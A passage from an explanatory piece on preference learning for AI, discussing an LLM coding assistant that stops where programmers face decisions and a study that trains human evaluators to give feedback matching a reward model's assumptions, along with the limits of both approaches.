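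*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant fills in text that is easy to predict and stops where the programmer probably has a decision to make. This assumes that the assistant can safely make predictable choices for the programmer, which may be wrong when she wants something unusual.

### Changing how people give feedback

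Researchers can also try to make people's feedback fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this: showing people the quantities that the model assumes they compare, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. All three had significant effects on people's choices. The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want.

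In the earlier example of the two car clips, most untrained evaluators would probably reject the clip that ends just before a crash, even though the reward within it is higher. If the reward model is based on the assumption that people add up the reward within each clip, evaluators could learn to do that and ignore the coming crash. Their choices would then fit that assumption.

This assumes that people can follow the rule, that they keep following it after the training ends, and that practising it doesn't change what they value. It also seems more practical for paid evaluators than for someone who just wants to book a flight. Showing people the assumed quantities is even harder outside an experiment. Researchers can calculate those quantities in a game whose reward function they chose, but in ordinary use they are still trying to find out the reward function. The training also doesn't help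 with missing features. A woman who follows the assumed rule perfectly will still choose flights partly to avoid take-offs, and R will still have no feature for take-offs.
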